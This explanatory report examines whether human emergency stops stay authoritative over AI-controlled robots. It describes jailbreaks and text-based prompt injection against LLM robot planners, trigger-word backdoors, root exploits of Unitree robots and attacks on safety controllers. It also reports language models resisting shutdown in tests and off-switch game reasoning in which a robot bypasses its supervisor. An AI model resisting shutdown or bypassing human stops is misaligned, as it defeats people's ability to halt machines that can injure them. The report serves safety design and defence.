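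All of this exists only on paper, and Petrie expects the hardware to take years to design and manufacture. The design is also meant for large numbers of powerful chips rather than for robots. If such a chip ran a robot's planning software, an expired licence would stop the planning, but the balance software and motor drives might be on other chips and keep running, so the robot would still need a separate way to stop its motors.

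### The Newag dispute

A firmware lock benefits whoever controls it, and that may not be the machine's owner. In Poland, a dispute over trains has centered on whether the manufacturer used software to lock out its competitors.

Some of Newag's Impuls trains broke down without explanation in independent workshops, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). SPS, an independent repair company, brought in a group of ethical hackers called Dragon Sector. The group reported finding code that immobilized trains under certain conditions, including when they had stood idle for too long or when their GPS position matched an independent workshop. Railway Supply reports that a member of the group put the idle limit at ten days and said that orders to investigate faults eventually covered 29 vehicles.

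Newag denies programming its trains this way. According to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, the company says an audit it commissioned did not confirm the locks. Newag also says it told the authorities about suspected unauthorized software changes before the hackers went public. Dragon Sector said in a statement quoted by Railway Technology that it did not change the code and that the trains still run their original software.

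Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector for more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, and Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry. The court cases were ongoing in May 2026, so the origin of the alleged locks is still disputed.

If Dragon Sector is right that the locks were part of the factory software, secure boot would have accepted them as validly signed. If outsiders altered the software, as Newag suspected, secure boot's signature check could have blocked the change. In either case, secure boot that only the maker could unlock would have made it harder for a repair company to install a corrected version.

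A robot's owner could hold the key instead of the maker. CIDER lets a device's new owner install a new public key, so a warehouse could decide which software its robots may run. The warehouse would then have to protect the private key and approve every security update, which is a lot to ask of a company that only uses the robots.

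## Have attackers reached the parts that stop a robot?

In 2017, malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which are supposed to shut the plant down when something goes wrong. A vulnerability record from 2020 describes how an intruder could disable an automatic stop on a transport robot, and researchers have since taken over the main controllers of robot dogs and humanoids several times. None of these cases shows a remote attacker defeating a stop wired directly to the motors' power. But hardly anyone tried, and an attack only tests such a stop if someone presses it during the attack.

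### Persuading the AI planner

A jailbreak is a request worded so that an AI model does something its makers trained it to refuse. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tried jailbreaks on three systems that plan with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The first was Dolphins, which is built on an open model and writes driving plans from video of the road. The second was the Jackal, a small wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics. The third was Unitree's Go2, a robot dog that takes spoken commands.

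The team chose seven harmful goals for each system, such as hitting a person or blocking a fire exit, and made five attempts at each. Its automated method, RoboPAIR, uses one language model to rewrite the request and others to score whether the answer is harmful and whether the robot could carry it out. The team also tried repeating the request with fewer details about the situation.

| System | Asked directly | Asked again with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
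|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The middle column is the most worrying because the attacks in it take no skill. A perfect score in 35 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 92 percent, and these attempts are not really independent because they repeat the same seven goals five times. The planners also date from 2024, so the figures do not show how often the attacks would succeed on newer models. Success also means different things in different rows. Dolphins only wrote a plan and no car moved, whereas an attempt on the Go2 counted only if the robot dog physically did what the attacker wanted.

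How much harm a jailbroken planner can do depends on which commands the rest of the robot accepts from it. The Jackal's planner could not adjust the sensors, bypass its list of permitted commands or control the conventional mapping and motion software. The Go2's maker had let the planner use a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Robey and colleagues got the planner to use it without breaking into the robot dog's computer, and the dog would then walk into anything in its path.

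Both robots refused every direct request to enter a keep-out zone, but RoboPAIR overcame that refusal in all five attempts on each robot. A keep-out zone that only the planner enforces is therefore much weaker than a geofence that separate software checks.

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a *Science Robotics* article by some of the same researchers, argues for layered safeguards. It should not be counted as a second experiment, because Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) attributes the test in which a robot agreed to deliver an explosive to earlier research that *Beyond alignment* cites. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes very similar tests as recent research with colleagues in the United States. Neither account gives new success rates.

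The article proposes explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that covers safe and unsafe actions. The rules and the training both act on the model that a jailbreak targets, so they may fail together. The checks could be more independent, but only if they run where the planner cannot change them. Barez, a co-author, also wants a physical emergency brake that works when the AI is wrong. Of these proposals, only the brake would clearly help after an attacker has compromised the planner.

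*Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026) reports that an AI can read text on a sign or poster through its cameras and treat it as an instruction. An outsider could try this with a sheet of paper, without speaking to the robot or having an account, key or radio.

### A planner with a hidden trigger

Unlike a jailbreak, which has to get past a model's refusals each time, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody trains into the model beforehand. It appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

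At Binghamton University in New York, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues planted backdoors in robot planners (*MuTRAP*, 2025). The planners use a large language model that runs on a central server. With each request, the robot sends a small add-on, a set of numbers that adapts the general model to a job such as kitchen work. An attacker can corrupt this add-on just by supplying some of its training data, without access to the robot's hardware or the model.

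The team tested seven language models with two trigger words each. When a request contained a trigger, the planner produced the attacker's plan in 97.3 to 100 percent of cases. Accuracy on requests without a trigger was at least 99.4 percent.

An owner who tested such a robot on ordinary chores would probably notice nothing wrong. In a household simulator, the team ran five of the models on six everyday tasks before and after the attack. Every model's average success rate rose, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Results for single tasks rose or fell much more, but the planners failed about half of their tasks anyway, so a single failure would not arouse suspicion.

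A tester who doesn't know the triggers could still find some backdoors by adding random words to requests. In a version with ten triggers, words that were not triggers set off the malicious plan up to 2.5 percent of the time. At that maximum rate, 100 random words would expose the backdoor about 92 percent of the time, assuming each word acts independently. When triggers were chosen by the cruder method of earlier studies, the rate was as high as 71.6 percent, so a few words would be enough. This test takes little effort, but an attacker who knows about it can train the backdoor to be more selective.

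Al Nahian and colleagues also gave a malicious plan to a real robot, an industrial arm on a wheeled base. When asked to serve an apple, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and used it on a toy hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but they gave no success rate for the hardware, and the high percentages describe only the planning.

The team has also built a defence called PROTEA, in which another language model reviews the plan step by step before the robot acts. Popular Science reports that Shiqi Zhang, a professor on the team, calls it "reasonably accurate" at catching harmful plans. It may be useful as a filter, but even a PL c safety function is allowed to fail dangerously only about once in several hundred thousand hours.

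None of these planner studies includes an attack on a stop circuit or reports an attempt to stop the robot during an attack. An emergency stop wired to the motor drives should still work in all of them, because the attacker controls only the plan. An on-screen stop button should also work, provided the planner has no command that affects the software behind it. The Go2's obstacle avoidance shows why it is worth checking which commands the planner has.

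### Full control of Unitree's computers

In September 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, researchers disclosed ways to gain root access (full administrative control) on Unitree's robots.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the first of these, UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. The flaw gave an attacker within radio range root access to the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. All four models have it because they share firmware. MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes all Unitree models as sharing one code base and lists Go2 firmware up to version 1.1.8 and G1 firmware up to 1.4.4 as affected.

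The researchers called UniPwn "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in its addition to the MITRE entry, marked the attack as not automatable, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The researchers' account is plausible because the robots have the necessary radio and run the same software, but the proof of concept they described only restarted a robot and did not show one infecting another.

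The severity score of 7.3 out of 10 is also a poor guide to physical danger, because the scoring scheme has no entry for the harm a moving machine could do to people. It is based on ratings of high for the effect on confidentiality and integrity and zero for availability, although the demonstration restarted the robot.

Unitree had stopped answering Makris and Finisterre in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them "in the near future". Some robots were already in use outside the laboratory, and Makris worried in particular about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing.

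The December disclosure came at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to the club's *Schedule*, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported several routes into Unitree's robots. In one, they manipulated the robot's AI agent through its input until they could run programs as root. Another used the company's cloud service and could let an attacker take over any G1 connected to the internet. heise online's *39C3* adds that the G1's radio remote control used no encryption and only very weak authentication.

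A successful jailbreak of the Jackal gave the attacker only the commands its planner was allowed to send. On Unitree's robots, manipulating the AI agent led to control of a computer underneath it, where the limits on the planner no longer apply. A maker therefore cannot assume that limiting the planner's commands will contain an attacker who manipulates the AI through language.

The team also modified Unitree's software to unlock movements that the company had blocked on consumer versions of the G1. This defeated a firmware lock, not a stop mechanism, but attackers might also be able to remove a speed limit enforced the same way. A person who has time to press the stop button on a robot limited to 0.25 metres a second may not have time when it walks at 1.5. Neither account of the talk states whether these flaws have been patched.

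### A flaw that can pass between robots

Security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed UniBLEed in August 2026 after about three months of work on a Unitree G1. It gives attackers root access by two separate routes, one through the local network and one through Bluetooth. Neither required a login on the robot. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the affected versions as G1 EDU firmware up to 1.5.2, as does VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*. The EDU is the version for research and teaching.

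According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the Bluetooth route reaches the robot's locomotion computer, which controls walking. A controlled halt depends on that computer's software, so an attacker there could interfere with stopping as well as change the robot's tasks.

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that a compromised G1 could use the same attack on others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this with two robots in one room. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats the claim that the infection could continue from robot to robot indefinitely. The test is strong evidence that one robot can infect another, but not that an outbreak would cross a warehouse, where distance, walls, different firmware versions and failed attempts would all slow it. How such an outbreak would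 affect stopping a whole fleet is a separate question.

Unitree handled this disclosure much better than the first. It paid Laflamme $5,000 and fixed the cloud service, which had been giving out a robot's secret key without checking whether the requester owned it. That fix closed the path that let a stranger attack any G1. The Bluetooth flaws in the robot itself are harder to repair, and when Laflamme published, someone with an account linked to a robot could still obtain that robot's key. As of 28 August 2026, The Hacker News had been unable to verify that any firmware version fixes either route.

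NIST's *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes another flaw that could let an unauthorized person alter Unitree's firmware updates without the robot rejecting them. The flaw appeared to affect all of the company's current products as of 26 February 2026. Makris had already warned that an intruder could hide a program in a robot's start-up routine and block new firmware without the owner knowing. An owner who suspects a break-in therefore can't be sure that installing an update will remove the intruder.

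### What root access would do to a stop

None of these accounts of the Unitree disclosures reports a test of a physical stop. Laflamme said an attacker could disable collision detection "and other safety checks" on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds. The access he had makes that plausible, but the coverage describes no demonstration of it.

An attacker who controls the robot's software could disable a stop that runs in that software. In the Siemens work cell described earlier, the emergency stop only sends a request to the G1's own software. An attacker with root access to the locomotion computer could make the walking software ignore the request, and the robot would keep walking even if the industrial button, the light curtain and the external safety-rated controller all worked correctly. This follows from the design, although neither the Siemens team nor Laflamme reports trying it.

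The radio cut-off on some of Unitree's robot dogs is a harder case, because the main controller may be unable to override it. A team that already has root access could easily test this, and the result would be more useful to owners than another way to break into the robot.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The long list of Unitree flaws is therefore weak evidence that its robots are less secure than more expensive ones that few outsiders can buy. Researchers also seldom publish attacks that failed. Both biases make the published cases unsuitable for estimating what share of robots an attacker could take over, but the cases do show that designers should plan for an attacker taking over the main controller.

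### Industrial robots and their safety settings

Research on factory robots came closer to the safety layer several years earlier. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, took over the controller of an ABB arm. They could make the arm move less accurately and falsify what the operator saw, for example by showing the motors as off when they were on.

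A false display leaves the emergency-stop circuit intact, but someone who believes the motors are off sees no reason to press the button and may walk into the cell. An interlock on the gate protects against this because it stops the arm whatever the screen shows. The study demonstrated control of the robot and its display but did not show that the wired emergency stop would fail.

The security company IOActive found in *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017) that an attacker on the network could change the safety settings of arms from Universal Robots. These arms often work next to people without a fence, so limits on speed, force and position provide much of the protection that a fence otherwise would. If an attacker loosened those limits, the arm could hit somebody harder before the safety system stopped it.

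That attack altered a safety function, which the Unitree disclosures did not demonstrate. The function limited the arm's motion, and the published result does not show that the red button stopped working. Headlines about "disabled safety" can easily confuse the two. If the button still cuts the power, a bystander can press it after the first blow to keep the arm from striking again.

The closest published case to a disabled stop on a robot concerns MiR, a Danish maker of mobile robots that carry goods through factories and hospitals. CVE-2020-10276, a public vulnerability record from 2020, describes weak access protection on the robots' programmable safety controller. An intruder could load a manipulated program into the controller and disable the stop that the laser scanners trigger automatically when an object comes too close. This is a protective stop, although the record calls it an emergency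 stop.

After such a change, the robot's navigation software would still steer it around obstacles, so staff might not notice the problem until someone stepped out too suddenly for the software to react and the scanners failed to stop the robot. A daily test of the red button would not reveal the problem unless staff also put an obstacle in front of the scanners.

The record does not cover the red emergency stop button. If the button's signal passes through the same safety controller, a manipulated program might ignore that signal too and keep the robot running, unless the button also cuts the motor power through its own contacts.

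### Triton

Triton is the clearest evidence that real attackers, and not only researchers, target safety controllers. FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack, described it in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (2017). The controllers belonged to a system designed to safely halt a petrochemical process if pressure, temperature or another reading became dangerous. Although they were not part of a robot, they were the same kind of equipment as the programmable safety controllers of a large robot installation.

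The intruders gained access to an engineering workstation, the computer staff use to program the safety controllers. They then tried to reprogram the controllers, which were Triconex units from Schneider Electric. Some of the controllers went into a safe state after detecting a mismatch between the programs on their redundant processors. That shut the process down, which led the plant's operator to investigate.

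The stop therefore worked, in that the process halted. Duplication, which engineers had added to catch failing parts, also caught a clumsy intrusion. Relying on that would be a mistake. The processors disagreed because something in the attack went wrong, and an intruder who loaded the same altered program into all of them might have caused no disagreement. The plant would then have kept running with a safety system that no longer worked, and nobody would have known until the system was needed.

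Triconex controllers are certified for functions up to SIL 3. The certificate was correct, but it covers accidental failures, not deliberate intrusions like this one.

The controllers also had a physical key switch that determined whether they would accept a new program, and at this plant it was set to allow programming. Turning the key might have blocked the attack. Robots' safety controllers need the same kind of switch, and it needs to be kept locked except during programming, because leaving it unlocked for the convenience of maintenance staff also lets anyone else who reaches the network change the program.

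The accounts of the 2025 and 2026 Unitree disclosures do not describe an attack on a separate safety controller. The G1 may not have one, since the Siemens team had to place its own safety controller outside the robot.

| Component reached | Case | Demonstrated or reported effect | Was the stop tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI planner | RoboPAIR, 2024 | Harmful plans and actions; obstacle avoidance switched off on the Go2 | Not examined |
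| AI planner | Binghamton backdoor, 2025 | Malicious plans on a trigger word; one demonstration with a toy knife | Not examined |
| Main controller | UniPwn, 2025 | Root access to four Unitree models; robot restarted | Not examined |
| Main controller | Chaos Communication Congress, 2025 | Root access through the AI agent; takeover through the cloud; blocked movements unlocked | Not examined |
| Main controller | UniBLEed, 2026 | Root access to the G1's locomotion computer; spread tried with two robots | Not examined |
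| Main controller and display | ABB arm, 2017 | Inaccurate motion; false status shown to the operator | Defeat of the wired stop not shown |
| Safety settings | Universal Robots arms, 2017 | Safety limits changed | Limits defeated; defeat of the red button not shown |
| Safety controller | MiR robots, 2020 | Manipulated safety program could be loaded | Automatic stop could be defeated, according to the record; red button not addressed |
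| Safety controller | Triton, 2017 | Attempt to reprogram a plant's safety controllers | No planned test; some controllers failed safe and halted the process |

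## What changes if the robot's own AI works against being stopped?

A robot's AI already has the access to the main controller that an outside attacker would have to gain. Whether anyone can stop the robot depends on whether the AI accepts a stop and whether it can physically prevent one.

A robot will halt if its AI is willing to stop, even if the stop button is only an icon on a screen. It will also halt, whether or not the AI is willing, if the button removes motor torque through hardware that the AI cannot influence. But engineers can directly inspect only the hardware. A circuit diagram shows whether any signal from the main controller reaches the stop circuit, and no comparable diagram exists for what an AI will do when someone reaches for the button.

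### What it means to accept a stop

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it should repair the button or at least report the fault. It must also preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, so it may build new AI systems only if they are corrigible too.

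A robot cannot finish its task once it is switched off, so almost any task gives it a reason to stay on, even if it has no survival instinct. Soares and colleagues show that it is hard to fix this by rewarding the AI for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points. If shutting down on request is worth 2, the AI gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 15, the AI gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. At exactly 10 it gains from neither, but it also has no reason to report a broken button. None of the proposals in the paper met all of the team's requirements.

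Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that AI agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even at a cost. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the condition that the AI cares only about what happens afterwards and not about whether it interfered with the button. An AI that gives weight to people's wishes would care about both, and would treat a request to stop as evidence that carrying on may do harm. Thorstad compares such an AI to a dog that would rather eat something foul but drops it when told to.

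This is a good reply to the claim that resistance is inevitable. It helps less with a warehouse robot, whose owner can't reliably check how much weight the AI gives to people's wishes. Thorstad is also arguing against the claim that AI would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, whereas a robot's stop has to work even when the worst outcome is a broken arm.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses the narrower problem that a robot learning by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. Outdoor trips therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner would prefer it to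 fetch boxes.

An AI is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning rates an action by the best that could follow it, so a forced stop does not lower the rating. Sarsa rates an action by what actually followed, so it needs a modification to be safely interruptible.

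The guarantee assumes that the operators have specified the right reward, so it doesn't cover an AI with the wrong aims. It also allows the AI to ignore some button presses early in training so that it can explore. The share it obeys then rises towards 100 percent. That is fine in a simulator, but no emergency stop on a real robot could work that way.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the AI uncertain about what people want. In the game, a robot's only aim is to benefit a human, but it does not know how much a possible action is worth to her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

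Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Being off is worth 0.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| Defers to a faultless human | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Defers to a human who errs 30% of the time | 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 | 5.7 |

A faultless human blocks the action only when it would do harm. This avoids a loss of 20 points in one case out of ten, so deferring beats acting by an average of 2 points. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working even though it estimates a 90 percent chance that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational human is the best choice whenever the robot assigns some probability to both benefit and harm.

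The human who errs 30 percent of the time still catches most harmful actions, which is worth 1.4 points, but she also blocks 30 percent of the good ones, which costs 2.7. A robot devoted entirely to her interests would now do better by bypassing her. If her error rate is $\varepsilon$, deferring is worth

$$9 - 11\varepsilon$$

so the robot defers only while she errs less than 2/11 of the time, or about 18 percent.

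Needless stops reduce the value of deferring more than missed harmful actions do. If the supervisor misses 30 percent of the harmful actions but never blocks a good one, deferring is worth 8.4. If she catches every harmful action but blocks 30 percent of the good ones, it is worth 6.3. This robot would therefore defer to an inattentive supervisor but bypass one who stops it too often. Emergency stops need a robot that tolerates needless stops, because the standard calls for people to press the button without first weighing the consequences.

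The robot also tolerates less human error as it grows more confident that acting is safe. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 percent, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a faultless human is worth 9.9. A human error rate of 2 percent is then enough to make it act alone. If its confidence is misplaced, the robot bypasses the switch when people most need it. Designers could make the robot less confident than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful.

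Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error more leniently than a flat 30 percent rate would, because they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes that assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not defer to the child. They are right, but the same reasoning would let a robot overrule a warehouse worker whom it wrongly believes to be mistaken.

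The case for deferring depends on several other assumptions, most importantly that the robot and the human want the same thing. If the action is worth 10 to the robot for its own aims, regardless of how it affects the human, then deferring to a faultless human is worth only 9, so the robot has no reason to wait for her. A deceptive AI is in this position, and making it less certain about human preferences would not help, because it isn't trying to satisfy them.

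The robot must also lose nothing by asking. If waiting for an answer lost the robot 3 points, deferring to a faultless human would be worth 6, and the robot would act without asking. The human must be the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might bypass the switch first and then consult that source. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning about human preferences, or might not be certain that what it learns is correct.

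In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even an AI that shares the human's goals, working with a perfectly rational human, sometimes does best by acting without asking the human first. In one example, an AI helps delete files on a computer. The human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which system the deletion code was written for. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. The best joint strategy is for the AI to run old code without asking and to ask before running new code. The average payoff is 1.75, compared with 1 if the AI always asks.

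Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less, so better operator displays are not a dependable fix. A robot that reads dozens of sensors many times a second will nearly always have information that the person at the button lacks.

### Tests of whether AI models accept shutdown

In Palisade Research's *Technical Report* of February 2026, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Software handled the shutdown signal in these trials. An alternative explanation is that the model's instructions were ambiguous, because it had been given a task that the shutdown would keep it from finishing.

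Experiments without a robot support that explanation for some models. Thorstad reports that a DeepMind team eliminated resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. In a one-week project for BlueDot, a participant made a similar change and saw one model's rate of resistance fall from about 15 percent to zero, with 100 runs before and 100 after. But Schlatter (2026) reports in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 percent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Models also obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions and is where a robot maker would naturally put it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

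Which explanation is correct matters to the maker, because clearer instructions can fix confusion but not hidden aims. Under either explanation, such a model would not be safe enough to replace a stop circuit. Zero cases of resistance in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. In a fleet of 10,000 humanoids with one emergency stop each per week, 3 percent would mean about 15,600 resisted stops a year. More runs would narrow the estimate for an AI that behaves the same way in tests and at work, but a deceptive AI could pass a million runs and still resist being stopped at work.

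### Why an AI cannot talk a motor into turning

Safe torque off works against an AI on the main controller for the same reason it works against an intruder there. Separate hardware cuts the motor's power, and no command can restore it. A more intelligent AI can't restore it either, because it can still only send commands.

The argument holds only if the AI really is confined to the main controller. That puts three requirements on the design:

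- The main controller must have no way to change the safety controller's program, the drives' stop circuits or the latch that holds the stop. This includes update and diagnostic connections.
- The stop button, its wiring and the reset must be protected from the robot's own limbs. A chatbot has no hands, but a humanoid does.
- No other machine that the AI can command may be able to release the stop.

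Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a smarter-than-human AI might find a way around limits that looked solid to its designers. In a robot, the main risk is a wiring mistake. The AI can't power a motor while its drive is blocked, but the designer may have overlooked a connection that lets the main controller unblock it. An AI with no incentive to resist would be better still, but nobody yet knows how to build one and prove that it has no such incentive, so for now robots also need hardware shutdown mechanisms.

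Even a perfect hardwired stop halts only the robot's body. The AI may keep running on the main controller or on a server, where it can still reach other systems through the network.

### The person who has to press the button

A hardwired emergency stop works only if someone sees a reason to press it, can reach it and acts in time. In the off-switch game, deferring to a human who never presses the button has a payoff of 7, the same as acting without asking, so a working button adds nothing if nobody sees a reason to press it.

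A performance level is a measure of the circuit's reliability, and Orseau and Armstrong's model begins only after someone has pressed the button, so neither accounts for whether a person presses it in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a person notices the danger nine times out of ten, can then reach the button nine times out of ten, and is then quick enough nine times out of ten. With a circuit that works 999 times in 1,000, the stop succeeds 72.8 percent of the time. Making the circuit a thousand times more reliable raises that to 72.9 percent.

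Multiplying the figures assumes that the three human steps fail independently. A deceptive AI could make them fail together, because it influences what the person sees as well as where and when the robot moves.

An AI in the main controller could falsify a display, as researchers did on the ABB arm, so people need information that does not come from that controller. A light that shows whether the motors have power should get its signal from the stop circuit. Staff also need a rule for when to press the stop button that does not depend on the AI's account of what it is doing. They should not have to justify each press afterwards, because workers who expect an argument will hesitate.

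Someone ten metres from the nearest button needs almost seven seconds to walk there, and a robot moving at the same pace covers ten metres in that time. Buttons have to be close to where people work and placed so that nobody has to step into the robot's path to press one.

An emergency stop is poorly suited to harm that happens too fast for a person to react or that is hard to notice. A blow from a robot arm is obvious but may leave less than a second to respond, so something other than the main controller has to enforce limits on speed and force in advance. When a robot packs the wrong medicine, a person has hours to respond, but the robot appears to be working normally, so someone has to check what is in the boxes before they go out.

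Controls that require continuous permission let a person react faster, because they only have to let go of a grip, but the person still needs a reason to let go. A heartbeat signal that a device sends automatically does not show that anyone is watching.

There appears to be no published test of a capable, deceptive AI against a certified hardwired stop. If the AI is truly confined, the circuit's behaviour is fairly predictable from its design. Much less is known about how long an operator would keep trusting a robot that gave no sign of trouble.

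## What design would keep human override authoritative?

Human override is authoritative if pressing stop removes torque from the motors within a fixed time, whatever the main controller does, and only a person can restore that torque. The design below is meant to meet both conditions for a 66-kilogram warehouse humanoid that carries bins and walks at up to 1.5 metres a second. Engineers already use its parts elsewhere, but nobody appears to have published a test of the complete design.

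### Permission from three places

The motors can produce torque only while three signals are on:

$$\text{torque} = B \wedge S \wedge M$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". $B$ comes from the stop buttons, $S$ from the safety controller and $M$ from the main controller. Each signal holds one switch closed, and the switches are in series, so opening any of them removes the torque. An intruder who takes over the main controller can keep $M$ on indefinitely, but pressing a stop button still turns $B$ off and removes the torque.

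In this arrangement, the main controller can request a stop but has no message for rejecting or cancelling one. When a stop begins, the safety controller notifies the main controller, which can use the remaining time to halt the robot and sit it down. The countdown continues whether or not the main controller replies.

An intruder who controls the balance software could misuse even the power to request a stop, making the robot collapse at a bad moment. Removing that power would help little, because the intruder could still use the balance software to make the robot fall.

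The safety controller needs its own small battery. If it loses power completely, $S$ turns off and the robot stops. But if the voltage only sags, its processor can skip instructions or freeze with its output on, and a main controller that manages the robot's battery might be able to cause such a sag on purpose. A separate battery prevents this, and a voltage monitor turns $S$ off if that battery runs low.

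### Two ways to remove torque

Safe torque off in each of the 29 joint drives blocks the motor current. A contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed, also disconnects the drives from the battery. The two fail for different reasons. A design error in the blocking circuit could affect all 29 joints at once, but the contactor would still work. If the contactor's contacts weld together, the drives can still block the current.

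The drives block the current first, and the contactor opens a tenth of a second later, because breaking a large current draws an arc that can weld the contacts. Even alone, the contactor would act almost at once. If the drives' capacitors store 5 millifarads at 48 volts, they hold

$$\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2 \approx 5.8\ \text{joules}$$

which would run a 500-watt motor for about 12 milliseconds. A falling body also turns the motors, which then act as generators, so the circuit needs a resistor to absorb that energy.

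If a maker buys the drives, the safety controller and the main computer from one supplier, all of them may share a processor, software library or signing key, and a single flaw could then defeat both $S$ and $M$. Mixing brands only partly helps, because different brands may contain the same chip. Having the button's own contacts open the contactor is cheaper and more reliable, because that path contains no software.

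A hardware timer gives the main controller one second to halt and sit the robot down before torque is cut off, so a person should be about 3.1 metres away when the button is pressed. The contactor has its own timer, so one stuck timer cannot delay both cut-offs. Some robots will still be upright after that second and will fall. Relays that short-circuit the motor windings could soften the fall, because a shorted motor resists turning even without power or software.

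At the start of each shift, while the robot sits in its dock, the safety controller opens each cut-off in turn and checks that the current stops. This test detects welded contacts and contactors that somebody has bridged with wire. It cannot detect a bridged stop button, so a person also has to press each button. Someone with tools and an hour alone with the robot can defeat any of these parts. Seals and daily checks reveal tampering but do not prevent it.

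### Keys, resets and a handle to pull

The safety controller's program memory accepts new code only while a switch behind a locked hatch is closed, so nothing on the network can change the program. At the plant that Triton attacked, staff had left the equivalent key in the programming position. In this design, opening the hatch turns $S$ off, and the robot cannot work until someone closes the hatch. A humanoid that opened its own hatch would lose torque before it could do anything inside. Another robot could still open it, so the hatch needs a lock and the key should be kept outside the warehouse.

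The technician's laptop may itself carry malware, so the safety controller also checks the maker's signature on any new code.

Safety controllers also need updates, and this rule makes updating slow. If each visit takes 15 minutes, updating 10,000 robots once takes 2,500 hours of work. Four updates a year would keep about five people busy full time, which is practical for a small program that seldom changes but not for one that changes every week. The last robots to be updated may run flawed firmware for weeks, but their stop buttons will still work because $B$ does not pass through that firmware.

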